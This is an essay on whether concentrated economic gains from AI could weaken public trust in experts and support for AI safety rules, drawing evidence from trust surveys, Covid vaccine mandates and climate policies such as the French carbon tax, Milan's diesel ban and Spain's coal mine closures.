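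Americans trust scientists more than they trust the federal government. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, while 22% trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Trust in the government had fallen to 17% by September 2025. This kind of gap isn't unique to the United States. *In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust* found that people in all eight places surveyed trusted health experts most and politicians least.

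Long-term survey data from the United States are hard to reconcile with the claim that economic unfairness lowers trust in experts. The General Social Survey has asked Americans the same questions since the early 1970s. Between then and 2018, the country became much more unequal and the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in Congress fell from about 24% to 6%, but the share with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community stayed near 40%.

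Confidence in scientists fell after 2020 and split by party. In Pew's 2024 survey, 88% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 66% of Republicans. Inequality is a poor explanation for a change so sudden and so much larger in one party than the other.

Some surveys suggest that trust in one institution is linked to trust in others. Rose, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, analysed answers from more than 4,000 Britons in each of 2022 and 2023. The survey asked how far people trusted bodies such as the government, university researchers, large technology companies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to act in their interest. Trust fell into three groups, covering healthcare, other institutions and AI. People with high trust in one group tended to have high trust in the others, as if trusting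 were partly a personality trait.

If that is right, people who distrust AI companies will often distrust AI regulators too, but a scandal at the companies wouldn't necessarily make them distrust the regulators more. Between 2022 and 2023, trust in both groups of institutions rose, while trust in AI stayed about level. So these three kinds of trust can move separately over time, even though people who have one tend to have the others.

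A survey by the public relations firm Edelman seems to offer more direct support for the worry that economic unfairness lowers trust. The 2025 *Trust Barometer*, which covered more than 33,000 people in 28 countries, reported that 61% had a moderate or high sense of grievance, and that those with the most grievance distrusted business, government, the media and charities. But Edelman's definition of grievance includes the belief that government and business serve narrow interests, as well as the belief that the wealthy benefit unfairly. People who think the government serves narrow interests will naturally say they distrust it, so the result is partly true by definition.

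### Why comparing countries can't settle the question

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of trust in scientists, with nearly 72,000 respondents. Average trust was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People trusted scientists' ability more than their motives. About 78% thought scientists were qualified, but only 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

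Cologna and colleagues also found that trust in scientists was slightly higher in countries with more income inequality. The Wellcome Global Monitor, an earlier international survey, had found the opposite. Neither result is much evidence of whether rising inequality changes trust, because unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, including their wealth, schooling, religion and press freedom. The correlation can change direction depending on which countries a survey covers and which of these differences researchers adjust for.

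Distrust can also cause inequality. Where people don't trust the state, they may resist paying taxes for it to redistribute, which keeps the country unequal.

Comparisons over time reduce these problems but don't remove them. When Algan and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in each part of Europe, the estimated effect of unemployment on trust in parliament fell by more than half. Much of the original estimate came from southern Europe, which lost jobs and trust in the same years that it also had debt crises and spending cuts. Comparing only national averages would not have revealed this.

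A convincing test would compare similar people who differ only in what they know about who gains from AI. Researchers can create this difference in a short experiment, but they can't reproduce the effects of living through a decade in which a few companies become richer than most states.

### What industry money does to trust in experts

Concentrated gains could damage trust in experts even if nobody feels poorer. As AI companies get richer, they can hire more researchers and fund more university work, which leaves fewer experts who have never taken their money.

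In a 2019 Pew survey, *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts*, 58% said they trusted research less if industry had paid for it. Only 28% said the same of federally funded research, although few Americans trusted the government itself.

Survey answers may not reflect what people would do, but an experiment with doctors found a similar discount. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had. Industry funding reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe as much for rigorous trials as for sloppy ones. An AI company therefore can't count on people believing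 its results because it funded better tests.

Adding a respectable partner may not make people trust research that involves a company. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge invented research projects with different combinations of partners, such as universities, government agencies and companies. Including a company made people see the project as less fair and its findings as less legitimate. This judgement was about procedure and didn't depend on how much profit the company made.

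Openness and independence look more promising as remedies. In the Pew survey, 57% said they trusted findings more if the researchers published their data, and 52% if an independent committee had reviewed the work. This suggests funding AI evaluations through a public body or a general levy and publishing as much as security allows. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers removes one reason for suspicion, but another remains if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

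How much people discount an expert's claims should also depend on what the expert says. In *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had students read the views of a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued against his own interest for giving the courts more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. By this logic, a scientist paid by an AI company should be persuasive when she warns that its product is dangerous, unless listeners believe that frightening warnings are a sales technique. She should be less persuasive when she says the product is safe, because that claim serves her interest. Company money should therefore weaken reassurances more than it weakens warnings.

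## What vaccination shows about trust and protective rules

The fourth claim in the chain is that people with less trust support safety rules less. Vaccination offers a test because governments asked people to accept protection against a danger that most could judge only by listening to experts. Some vaccination rules also forced people to give something up, which may be when trust matters most.

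### Trust and sacrifice

In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), the political scientist Marc Hetherington argued that Americans' support for liberal welfare policies fell because they trusted the government less, not because they became more conservative. On his account, trust matters most when a policy asks people for a sacrifice and the benefit is uncertain or goes to someone else. Distrustful Americans still support Social Security pensions, which they expect to receive, but are warier of programmes for the poor. In a later newspaper article, as summarised by a Daily Kos contributor, he warned Democrats against moving left while so few voters trusted the system that would deliver their programmes.

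In a simple model, someone supports a policy if *q* × *v* > *c*, where *q* is her confidence that the policy will work as promised, *v* is what the promised benefit is worth to her, including any value she puts on helping others, and *c* is what she gives up. Suppose the benefit is worth $100 to her. If the policy costs her $60, she needs to be more than 60% confident, so a fall in confidence from 70% to 50% turns her against it. If it costs her $5, she supports it at either level of confidence.

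The sacrifice can also be one of principle. Hetherington and his co-author Thomas Rudolph told Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about the news, that trust affected whether liberals supported President George W. Bush's foreign policy. Conservatives already favoured military action, so their support didn't depend on trusting the government. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* reports the same pattern in domestic policy, with trust raising support for tax cuts only among liberals.

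This matters for AI because the safety coalition needs votes from people who dislike regulation. A conservative who pays nothing for an audit of OpenAI still has to compromise a principle to support it, and may need to trust the government more than a liberal would.

According to a paper for Third Way, an American think tank, mistrust also reduces support for future programmes whose effects are hard to predict and for existing ones whose effects people can see only indirectly. AI safety rules fit both descriptions, since people can't see a catastrophe that a rule has prevented. So Hetherington's account gives the pessimists some support, even on rules that require nothing of the public.

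The Brookings Institution's *In government America must trust* notes that scholars have linked America's widening economic gap to mistrust, and warns that mistrust could make necessary sacrifices impossible. But much of the evidence on trust and policy comes from surveys that measure both at once, and people may trust a government less because they dislike its policies.

### Populist votes and vaccine doubt

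*Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe* (Kennedy, 2019) compared populist parties' share of the vote in the 2014 European Parliament elections with the share of people who disagreed in a 2015 survey that vaccines were important, effective or safe. The comparison covered 14 countries, with about 1,000 people surveyed in each.

Countries with more populist voters had more people who doubted vaccines. The correlation was 0.79 for doubting that vaccines are important for children, 0.72 for doubting that they work, and 0.50 for doubting that they are safe. The last was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The results were stronger when Kennedy used national elections instead of European ones, and when he counted left-wing and right-wing populists together.

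Kennedy thinks that populism and vaccine doubt both come from a deep distrust of elites and experts among people left behind by the economy and politics. If he is right, vaccine doubt is a close parallel to the worry that concentrated gains from AI will weaken support for safety rules. But he measured populist votes and vaccine doubt, not economic hardship. Fourteen countries were too few to adjust for other differences, so he checked separately whether vaccine doubt was related to education, economic development or religion. It was not significantly related to economic development, which is weak evidence against his explanation.

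Comparing countries also can't show whether populist voters are the people who doubt vaccines. Research on individuals suggests that they often are. Stoeckel, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of vaccine hesitancy in Europe*, used a 2019 survey of 27,524 people across the European Union. Being on the left or the right made little difference to vaccine doubt, but people with anti-elite views were more likely to have doubts. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Political Populism* links populism more closely to distrust of vaccines than to a belief that they are useless.

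The effect on behaviour looks smaller. *Political Populism, Institutional Distrust and Vaccination Uptake* reports that people with more political discontent had 11.5% lower odds of being vaccinated. If 80% of contented people were vaccinated, about 78% of discontented people would be. Even this may overstate the effect of discontent, because the analysis assumes that distrust comes before the decision about vaccination.

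Public debate over a vaccine also seems to affect whether hostility to experts lowers uptake. A survey of Germans and Austrians in May and June 2021, described in *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions*, found that people who set common sense against scientists were less likely to have been vaccinated against Covid-19 or measles. They were no less likely to have had vaccines that the news rarely covered, such as the one against tick-borne encephalitis. General hostility to experts may likewise have little effect on opinions of AI evaluators until the news covers a decision the evaluators have made.

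### What compulsion does to willingness

In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed the same 2,018 Germans in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021. Each time, participants rated how far they would agree to be vaccinated if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Ratings ran from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"), and Schmelz and Bowles counted 0 and 1 as opposition.

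| Share of the panel opposed | If voluntary | If compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| Autumn 2020 | 18.3% | 42.6% |
| May 2021 | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| In all three surveys | 3.3% | 16.5% |

Only about one person in thirty opposed voluntary vaccination in every survey, but one in six consistently opposed compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of that second group had been willing at least once to be vaccinated voluntarily, so they objected more to the compulsion than to the vaccine. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, an earlier analysis of the first two surveys, reports that full agreement with enforced vaccination fell from 44% to 28% between spring and autumn 2020, while agreement with voluntary vaccination barely changed.

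Schmelz and Bowles then tried to predict who the consistent opponents were. Their model estimated each person's chance of being one, and they scored it by subtracting the average estimate for everyone else from the average for actual opponents. A perfect model would score 1 and a useless one 0. Using only age, education and other personal characteristics, the model scored less than 0.01 for voluntary vaccination and 0.03 for compulsory vaccination. Adding beliefs and attitudes, including trust in government, science and the media, raised the scores to 0.15 and 0.48.

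Beliefs therefore explained much more of the opposition when the rule involved force, as Hetherington's account implies. Part of the gap probably arises because consistent opponents of voluntary vaccination were so rare that they would be hard for any model to identify. Schmelz and Bowles acknowledge that the cause could also run the other way, because someone who has decided against a vaccine may come to distrust the people recommending it. Respondents were also asked whether they would be content to be vaccinated under a rule, which isn't quite the same as whether they supported the rule.

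The damage from making vaccination compulsory depended on timing. By late July 2021, about 73% of German adults had received at least one dose. Schmelz and Bowles calculated that a mandate at that point would have changed few opinions among the rest, and that nearly as many undecided people would have become willing to be vaccinated as would have become opposed.

### Certificates that worked without persuading anyone

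People can obey a rule they dislike. In 2021 several governments began to require proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants, gyms and cinemas. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2021) estimated how announcing these requirements affected the number of first doses. Canada's ten provinces made their announcements at different times, from early August to late September, so the researchers could compare provinces that had announced a requirement with those that hadn't yet. If, for example, first doses rose from 10,000 to 18,000 a week in a province that had made the announcement and from 10,000 to 11,000 in one that hadn't, the estimated effect would be 7,000 doses a week, the difference between the two increases.

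The real announcements raised weekly first doses by more than 60%. The researchers estimate that by the end of October 2021, certificates had raised the share of eligible people with a first dose by up to 5 percentage points in Canadian provinces, 4.7 points in Germany, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. The European estimates are less certain because they compare each country with its own earlier trend. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of this research, reports similar gains from another team, which cautioned that its method couldn't prove the certificates caused them.

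Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of Karaivanov's colleagues, was surprised that the announcement did so much before the rule took effect, according to the University of Tokyo's *The mandate effect* (2022). Many of the remaining unvaccinated people had evidently been putting off vaccination, or cared more about going to restaurants than about avoiding the vaccine. The team didn't study the politics of certificates.

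*Revisiting COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy around the world using data from 23 countries* reported a 2021 survey in which 63% of people supported requiring proof of vaccination for indoor activities and 74% supported it for international travel. Support was much lower among people who were hesitant about the vaccine. Hetherington's account would predict this gap, because the requirement puts almost no burden on vaccinated people and most of it on the hesitant minority.

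Some rules failed where the burdened minority was large or angry. Austria announced a general Covid vaccination mandate and then withdrew it as society became more polarised, according to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*. The Freedom Party, which had campaigned against the mandate, won the most votes in Austria's 2024 national election, though immigration and inflation also helped it. In Serbia, penalties for not vaccinating children had an immediate negative effect, possibly because people distrusted the state, according to *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe*.

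In 2017 Italy made childhood vaccines a condition of enrolling in state schools. Kennedy writes that the upper house voted to repeal the requirement after the populist Five Star Movement and League gained seats, but the repeal never became law.

### An official who broke his own rules

The clearest case of unfairness damaging confidence during the pandemic involved unequal treatment of rule-breakers, not money. On 22 May 2020 two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken lockdown rules by travelling 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid. Other officials who broke the rules had apologised and resigned, but Cummings kept his job and the government defended him.

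In *The Cummings effect*, Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) analysed 220,755 responses to a survey they had been running since before the Cummings scandal broke. The responses came from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments, which run health policy there and had no connection with Cummings, so their answers show what might have happened in England without the scandal.

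Confidence in the government fell by about 0.4 points in England between 21 and 25 May, according to The London Economic. Scotland and Wales had no comparable fall, and English confidence in the health service and in the supply of food and medicine held steady. Nearly a month after the story, confidence in the government had not recovered.

So people blamed the body that had behaved unfairly and went on trusting other institutions handling the same emergency. Cambridge University's Winton Centre found something similar over a longer period: trust in scientists stayed steady during 2020 while trust in policymakers declined. Similarly, after the financial crisis, Europeans who lost trust in their politicians continued to trust the police.

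The size of the effect is uncertain. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist at Nottingham Trent University, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect* that other public figures had already broken the rules, and that Cummings may have been a "last straw". He also thought that Scotland's chief medical officer, who broke the rules and was forced to resign, hadn't done the same damage, partly because someone had acted decisively. If so, most of the harm came from the failure to punish Cummings.

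The effect of this lost confidence on behaviour is less clear. Fancourt and colleagues found that compliance declined faster in England than in Scotland and Wales over the following three weeks. But England had begun to relax its lockdown earlier, which could have made people there less careful even without the scandal. Compliance was also falling before the story broke. The Nuffield Foundation's *Just over half of adults 'strictly' sticking to lockdown guidelines* reported that just over 50% of adults complied completely in late May, down from an average of 70%.

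The public inquiry into the pandemic took the stronger view. Its November 2025 report found that rule-breaking by politicians and advisers had undermined confidence and significantly increased the risk of people ignoring the rules, according to BBC News. The report cited polling from late 2021 in which almost half of respondents said they were unlikely to keep to Christmas restrictions because of reports of parties in Downing Street. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Baroness Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, said the public was entitled to expect rule-makers to obey their own rules.

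Yet support for restrictions did not fall with trust in the government. Large majorities in British polls supported the January 2021 lockdown, eight months after the Cummings story. People thought the danger was real, and they could support a rule even if they despised some of the people who had made it.

### Do drug-company profits explain the distrust?

Vaccine makers resemble AI companies in some ways. A few of them make very large profits from a technology that most people can't evaluate, and the experts who vouch for it sometimes have ties to the industry. In Queen Mary University of London's *Research shows link between rise of European populism and vaccine hesitancy*, Jonathan Kennedy says that vaccine distrust focuses on public health experts and the drug companies that promote vaccines. Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited 1998 paper linked a measles vaccine to autism, has presented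 himself as standing up to GlaxoSmithKline and Merck.

Dislike of drug companies does matter to some people who doubt vaccines. *The Politics of Covid Vaccine Hesitancy and Opposition* describes a 2019 Harris poll of 2,000 American adults in which 45% had doubts about vaccine safety. The two most common reasons, at 16% each, were articles people had read online and past secrets or wrongdoing by the drug industry. But people can object to wrongdoing without objecting to profits, and the other reasons had nothing to do with the industry.

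The response to AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine suggests that profits were not the public's main grievance. The company promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, while Pfizer took in about $37 billion from its own in 2021. After reports of rare blood clots, however, majorities in Germany and France told the polling firm YouGov in March 2021 that the AstraZeneca vaccine was unsafe, and far fewer said so of Pfizer's. Fear of the side effect outweighed any credit AstraZeneca got for giving up its profits. An AI company that shares its gains may get just as little credit from the public after a serious accident.

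People can also distrust the drug industry and still be willing to be vaccinated. *Vaccination readiness and political party preference in Germany* reports that trust in drug companies, medical institutions and experts was fairly low among voters of every party. On most other questions, only supporters of the radical-right Alternative for Germany leaned towards hesitancy. Because voters of every party shared this distrust, it can't explain why one party's supporters were more hesitant than the rest.

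American opinion on school vaccine requirements split in the same way. In 2019, 82% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school, but by late 2025 only 69% did. Support fell from 79% to 52% among Republicans and stayed at 86% among Democrats. Voters in both parties saw the same drug-company profits, so those profits can't explain a drop largely confined to Republicans.

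The pandemic offers two better explanations, one of which is compulsion. In September 2021 President Joe Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing. Republican politicians fought the rule, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. Some people who had never objected to school vaccination may have come to see all such rules as government overreach.

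The other explanation is official error. American health agencies first advised the public against wearing masks, then recommended them. In 2022 the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, admitted to serious mistakes in testing, data and communication. But Democrats and Republicans lived through the same mistakes and drew different conclusions. Party loyalty seems to have decided how people interpreted both the compulsion and the errors, though no study here separates the effects of party loyalty, compulsion and official error.

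### American vaccine policy since 2025

Suspicion of drug-company money did matter in another way, as a reason for dismissing experts. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. In June he removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, arguing that conflicts of interest had plagued it and that replacing all of them would restore public confidence. By then, such conflicts had already become much less common. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* that summer found that the share of committee members reporting them had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

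In January 2026 the CDC began recommending that all children be vaccinated against 11 diseases, down from 17. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own, longer schedule and challenged the changes in court. Several states had already formed alliances to issue vaccine advice independently of the federal government.

The clean sweep did not restore confidence. According to KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Most of the fall was among Democrats, who had trusted the agency most. They no longer believed that the agency spoke for experts, though they hadn't turned against experts or vaccines.

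This episode is the best support in the vaccine literature for the pessimists, because an appointed official with legal power over the committee used the charge that experts served rich companies to weaken a protective system. But a loss of public trust didn't cause the change, and most Americans still wanted school vaccine requirements. The change mainly affected opinion by lowering trust further.

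AI regulators could be vulnerable in the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would decide whether to suspend a model. A secretary hostile to safety rules could accuse the licensed verifiers of being too close to the companies they inspect and replace them. The accusation would sound more plausible the richer those companies were. A record of few conflicts of interest might not protect the verifiers, just as it didn't protect the vaccine committee. Fixed terms and removal only for stated causes would protect them better.

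### Who bears the burden of a rule

Vaccine rules bind the public, requiring parents to bring children to a clinic and adults to accept an injection and its small risk. Most AI safety rules bind a handful of companies, so someone who distrusts the government loses nothing when OpenAI has to submit to an audit, and may welcome it.

The difference also affects how much harm a distrustful minority can do. Stopping measles requires vaccinating about 95% of people, so the policy can fail if one in ten refuses. In Britain, coverage fell from 92% in 1995 to 79% in 2003 as Wakefield's claims spread, and confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. Testing AI models requires the cooperation of only a few developers, and a court can fine those that refuse. The tests can therefore go ahead even if one voter in ten doesn't believe in AI risk.

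Some AI rules would ask more of the public, however, and trust should matter more to them:

| Rule | What it asks of the public | Whom people would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and incident reports for developers | Almost nothing | Auditors, mainly not to be useless |
| A levy on computing to pay for safety work | Higher prices | The agency that spends the money |
| Identity checks for users of powerful models | Personal documents and some privacy | Whoever stores the data |
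| Delayed release | Months without a useful tool | Testers who say that the risk justifies the wait |
| Suspension of a model in use | Losing a tool people rely on for work | The official who orders it |
| A pause in development | Slower growth, and perhaps later medical advances | Scientists on the danger, and governments to make rivals stop too |

Under the inequality from Hetherington's account, people need different levels of confidence to support each of these rules. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 to a particular user if it worked. Testing might cost a developer $100 million, and if the developer passed all of that on to 50 million subscribers, each would pay $2. She would then support testing if she were more than 2% confident that it would work. She would need more than 30% confidence to support identity checks if she valued the lost privacy at $30, and more than 80% to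 support a pause that cost her $80. A scandal that cut her confidence from 50% to 25% would therefore end her support for identity checks but not for testing. She would have opposed the pause even before the scandal.

Someone who fears losing their job to AI may support a pause even with no confidence in scientists, because they would benefit from the pause itself. Trust should matter most among people who use AI heavily and expect to gain from it, and their number is growing.

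A rule that limits companies can also become a burden on the public. Once hundreds of millions of people work with a model, an emergency suspension that withdraws it for 45 days would burden all of them. Many would hear the reasons from an unfamiliar official, who might be unable to publish the evidence without helping criminals. Regulators could reduce this burden by acting before release, when nobody yet depends on the model, or by leaving an older version available.

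Concentrated gains matter more for rules of this kind because they affect whether people think everyone is making the sacrifice. Suppose a regulator held back a powerful model for six months while its developer kept using it privately to trade shares or design new products. The delay might be justified, since a few supervised users are less dangerous than millions of unsupervised ones. But to the people waiting, it would look much like the Cummings affair, with one rule for the public and another for insiders. A regulator could avoid this by applying the limits to the developer's own use as well.

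## What climate policy shows about costs, fairness and compensation

Vaccination rules involved an injection, while climate policies mostly cost people money. A fuel tax, a ban on old cars or the closure of a coal mine leaves some households poorer, and governments have often tried to compensate them. Climate policy therefore offers evidence on whether people turn against a protective policy when they think it unfair, and whether compensation restores their support, two questions that vaccination leaves open.

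### Fairness and trust in climate surveys

Pooled results from 89 datasets, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, show how strongly 15 beliefs and personal characteristics are each correlated with support for climate taxes and laws. The table lists some of these correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Belief or characteristic | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
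| Thinking the policy fair | 0.65 |
| Thinking the policy will work | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Right-wing or conservative views | −0.18 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Higher income | 0.04 |

Fairness and support share about 42% of their variation, but trust and support share only about 5%. These figures are the squared correlations.

People seem to care most about how a policy treats society as a whole. Support correlated at 0.73 with judgments that a policy shared its costs and benefits justly, and at 0.17 with judgments that it was fair "for me". Perceived fairness also correlated more strongly with support for regulations such as bans (0.78) than for taxes (0.57). This stronger link may not hold for AI safety rules, even though they are regulations, because the datasets cover only policies aimed at the public. People may not ask the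 same questions about a rule that binds a handful of companies.

Correlations also can't show that unfairness causes opposition. Someone who hates paying more for petrol may call the tax unfair because she hates it.

In the review *Public opinion about climate policies*, Fairbrother attributes public opposition to carbon taxes largely to political distrust, which seems to conflict with the weak correlation between trust and support in the table. Both can be right if distrust changes what people believe about a policy. A voter who distrusts the government will expect it to keep the money and will therefore call the tax unfair. Suppose trust affected support only in this way, and its correlation with perceived fairness were 0.35, a figure invented for illustration. Multiplying that by 0.65, the correlation between perceived fairness and support, gives about 0.23, which is the correlation between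 trust and support in the table. Trust can therefore be important even though its overall correlation with support is weak.

Support for climate policy correlated more strongly with trust in the bodies that apply policies, such as courts and the civil service (correlation of 0.43), than with trust in parties and governments (0.21). This comparison was exploratory, but if the pattern holds for AI, a trusted regulator could maintain public support for a rule even when few people trust the legislature that passed it.

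Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries for *Fighting Climate Change* and identified three beliefs that affect support for climate policies: whether a policy will cut emissions, how it will affect poorer households, and how it will affect the respondent's own household. Short videos that explained how the policies worked raised support, but videos that only described the damage from climate change did not. Campaigners for AI safety rules spend much of their effort describing the danger. The climate result suggests they might gain more support by explaining what an auditor does and who pays for the audit.

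### The French tax that most people wrongly expected to lose from

France introduced a carbon tax on fossil fuels in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It rose to €44.60 by 2018 and was due to reach €86.20 by 2022. The government put most of the extra revenue into its general budget. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests began to occupy roundabouts and march in Paris, and the government froze the tax.

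Many economists recommend a different design, a carbon tax with a dividend, which returns the revenue to every adult in equal payments. Richer households spend more on fuel, so they pay more tax, and the equal payment leaves most poorer households better off. In February and March 2019, while the protests continued, Douenne and Fabre described such a plan to 3,002 French people (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020). The tax would rise by €50 per tonne, and up to two adults per household would each get €110 a year. Petrol would cost €0.11 more per litre, diesel €0.13 more, gas 13% more and heating oil 15% more.

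The sums for two imaginary couples look like this if neither cuts its fuel use:

| | Couple in a town | Couple in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel | 700 litres of petrol × €0.11 = €77 | 1,500 litres of diesel × €0.13 = €195 |
| Heating | €800 gas bill × 13% = €104 | €1,200 oil bill × 15% = €180 |
| Total extra cost | €181 | €375 |
| Dividend | €220 | €220 |
| Result | Gain of €39 | Loss of €155 |

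The couple in the town is close to the average. Using household spending records, Douenne and Fabre estimated an average gain of €24 per *consumption unit*, a measure that counts a couple as 1.5 people because they share costs, or €36 for a couple. Their respondents expected to lose €89 per unit on average, or about €134 for a couple. About 70% of households would have gained, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and 10% approved of the plan.

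Ignorance only partly explains the mistake. Douenne and Fabre used each person's car, mileage and heating to estimate whether the household would gain, then told the person the result and said that such estimates were right in five cases out of six. Of the people who would gain but had expected to lose, only 12% changed their minds. People who learned that they would lose believed it much more readily. The bias was strongest among opponents of the tax and worse among highly educated people. In the version later published in a journal, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the two economists say that distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning could each explain why opponents discard good news. Motivated reasoning means accepting or rejecting evidence according to what one already wants to believe.

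The survey can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for AI. A French voter who had watched the government keep the revenue from earlier tax increases had reason to doubt a promise to pay it back, and her doubt would be a judgement about the government's record rather than a bias.

People's beliefs about their own gains did affect whether they accepted the tax. Douenne and Fabre tested this by offering versions that paid the dividend only to people below a certain income. Someone at the 35th percentile of income might see a version for the poorest 30%, which excluded him, or one for the poorest 40%, which included him. They assigned the versions at random, so a difference in acceptance between people with similar incomes must have come from the payment. In the version for the poorest 20%, 43% of those eligible accepted the tax, compared with 36% of the rest. From such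 comparisons, Douenne and Fabre estimated that convincing people they would gain made them 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. In a separate test, they told randomly chosen respondents that scientists agree that a carbon tax reduces pollution. From this they estimated that convincing people the tax would cut emissions made them about 40 points more likely to support it.

So a dividend could win many supporters if people believed in it. But if only 12 in 100 mistaken households change their minds, and half of those come to accept the tax, only 6 in 100 are won over. The information might have had more effect at a calmer time. In polls before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an increase in the carbon tax, though the polls did not specify the size of the increase or how the money would be used.

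### Milan's ban on older diesel cars

Financial losses from a ban on polluting cars changed votes in Milan. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced Area B, a zone that the most polluting cars could not enter on weekdays. It covered 72% of the city, and 97% of residents lived inside it. Owners of the banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income before tax. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition. Attilio Fontana, Lega's governor of the surrounding region, complained that "Milan is becoming a city for the rich only."

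For *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2023), Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues surveyed 1,073 car owners in January 2021 about how they had voted in the May 2019 European Parliament election. The city banned diesel cars that met the Euro 4 emissions standard, but still allowed Euro 4 petrol cars and both diesel and petrol cars that met the next standard, Euro 5. Diesel and petrol drivers might vote differently regardless of the ban, as might owners of older and newer cars. To remove both differences, the researchers took the gap in Lega voting between diesel and petrol owners of Euro 4 cars and subtracted the corresponding gap among owners of Euro 5 cars.

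The ban raised the chance of voting for Lega by 13.5 percentage points, in a sample where 24.4% voted for the party. The estimate is uncertain because only 293 respondents owned a banned Euro 4 diesel. But the two groups' voting had not diverged in the elections before the announcement, which makes other explanations less likely. The city didn't start excluding Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, so most of these drivers had yet to feel the loss in daily life when they voted.

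They hadn't turned against environmental protection. They were as likely as other drivers to want Italy to stop adding to climate change by 2050, and more likely to express interest in donating to a local clean-air group. They were also 36 points more likely to say protecting the environment was a job more for governments and big firms than for citizens. They seem to have resented having to pay for clean air that benefits everybody.

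From April 2019 the city offered grants towards a replacement car or a public transport pass, at first only to people on low incomes. Drivers who received one were no more likely than owners of legal cars to switch to Lega. This is the best evidence that compensation can stop a backlash, but Colantone and colleagues raise two doubts about it. Drivers had to apply, and those already inclined to vote for Lega may have been less willing to ask a left-wing mayor for help. The survey also counted any grant received by January 2021, so some of the money arrived after the vote it is supposed to have influenced. Drivers paid after the vote could have responded only to the expectation of a grant.

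The mayor's Democratic Party lost no detectable support among owners of banned cars. Most of Lega's new voters came from other parties, about half of them from very small ones. A backlash can therefore strengthen a policy's opponents without hurting the politicians who introduced it. In Ontario, however, voters who lived near new wind turbines punished the provincial government for its renewable energy policy, and the government weakened the policy even though most people in the province supported it.

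### How Spain closed its coal mines

Spain's government asked for a larger sacrifice and didn't lose votes over it. When the Socialists took office in June 2018, committed to climate policy, the coal industry was already dying. Fewer than 1,700 people still worked in coal mining, and the EU required mines that couldn't compete without subsidies to close by the end of 2018. The minister responsible, Teresa Ribera, spent six weeks negotiating with unions, mining companies and regional governments. In October they signed an agreement to close 28 mines by the end of 2019.

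Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining. The government also promised the mining areas €250 million between 2019 and 2027 to support new businesses and restore the land.

In the general election that followed in April 2019, the Socialists' vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in 108 municipalities covered by the agreement than in 416 others in the same three provinces. The gain was small, but governments usually lose votes where local jobs disappear.

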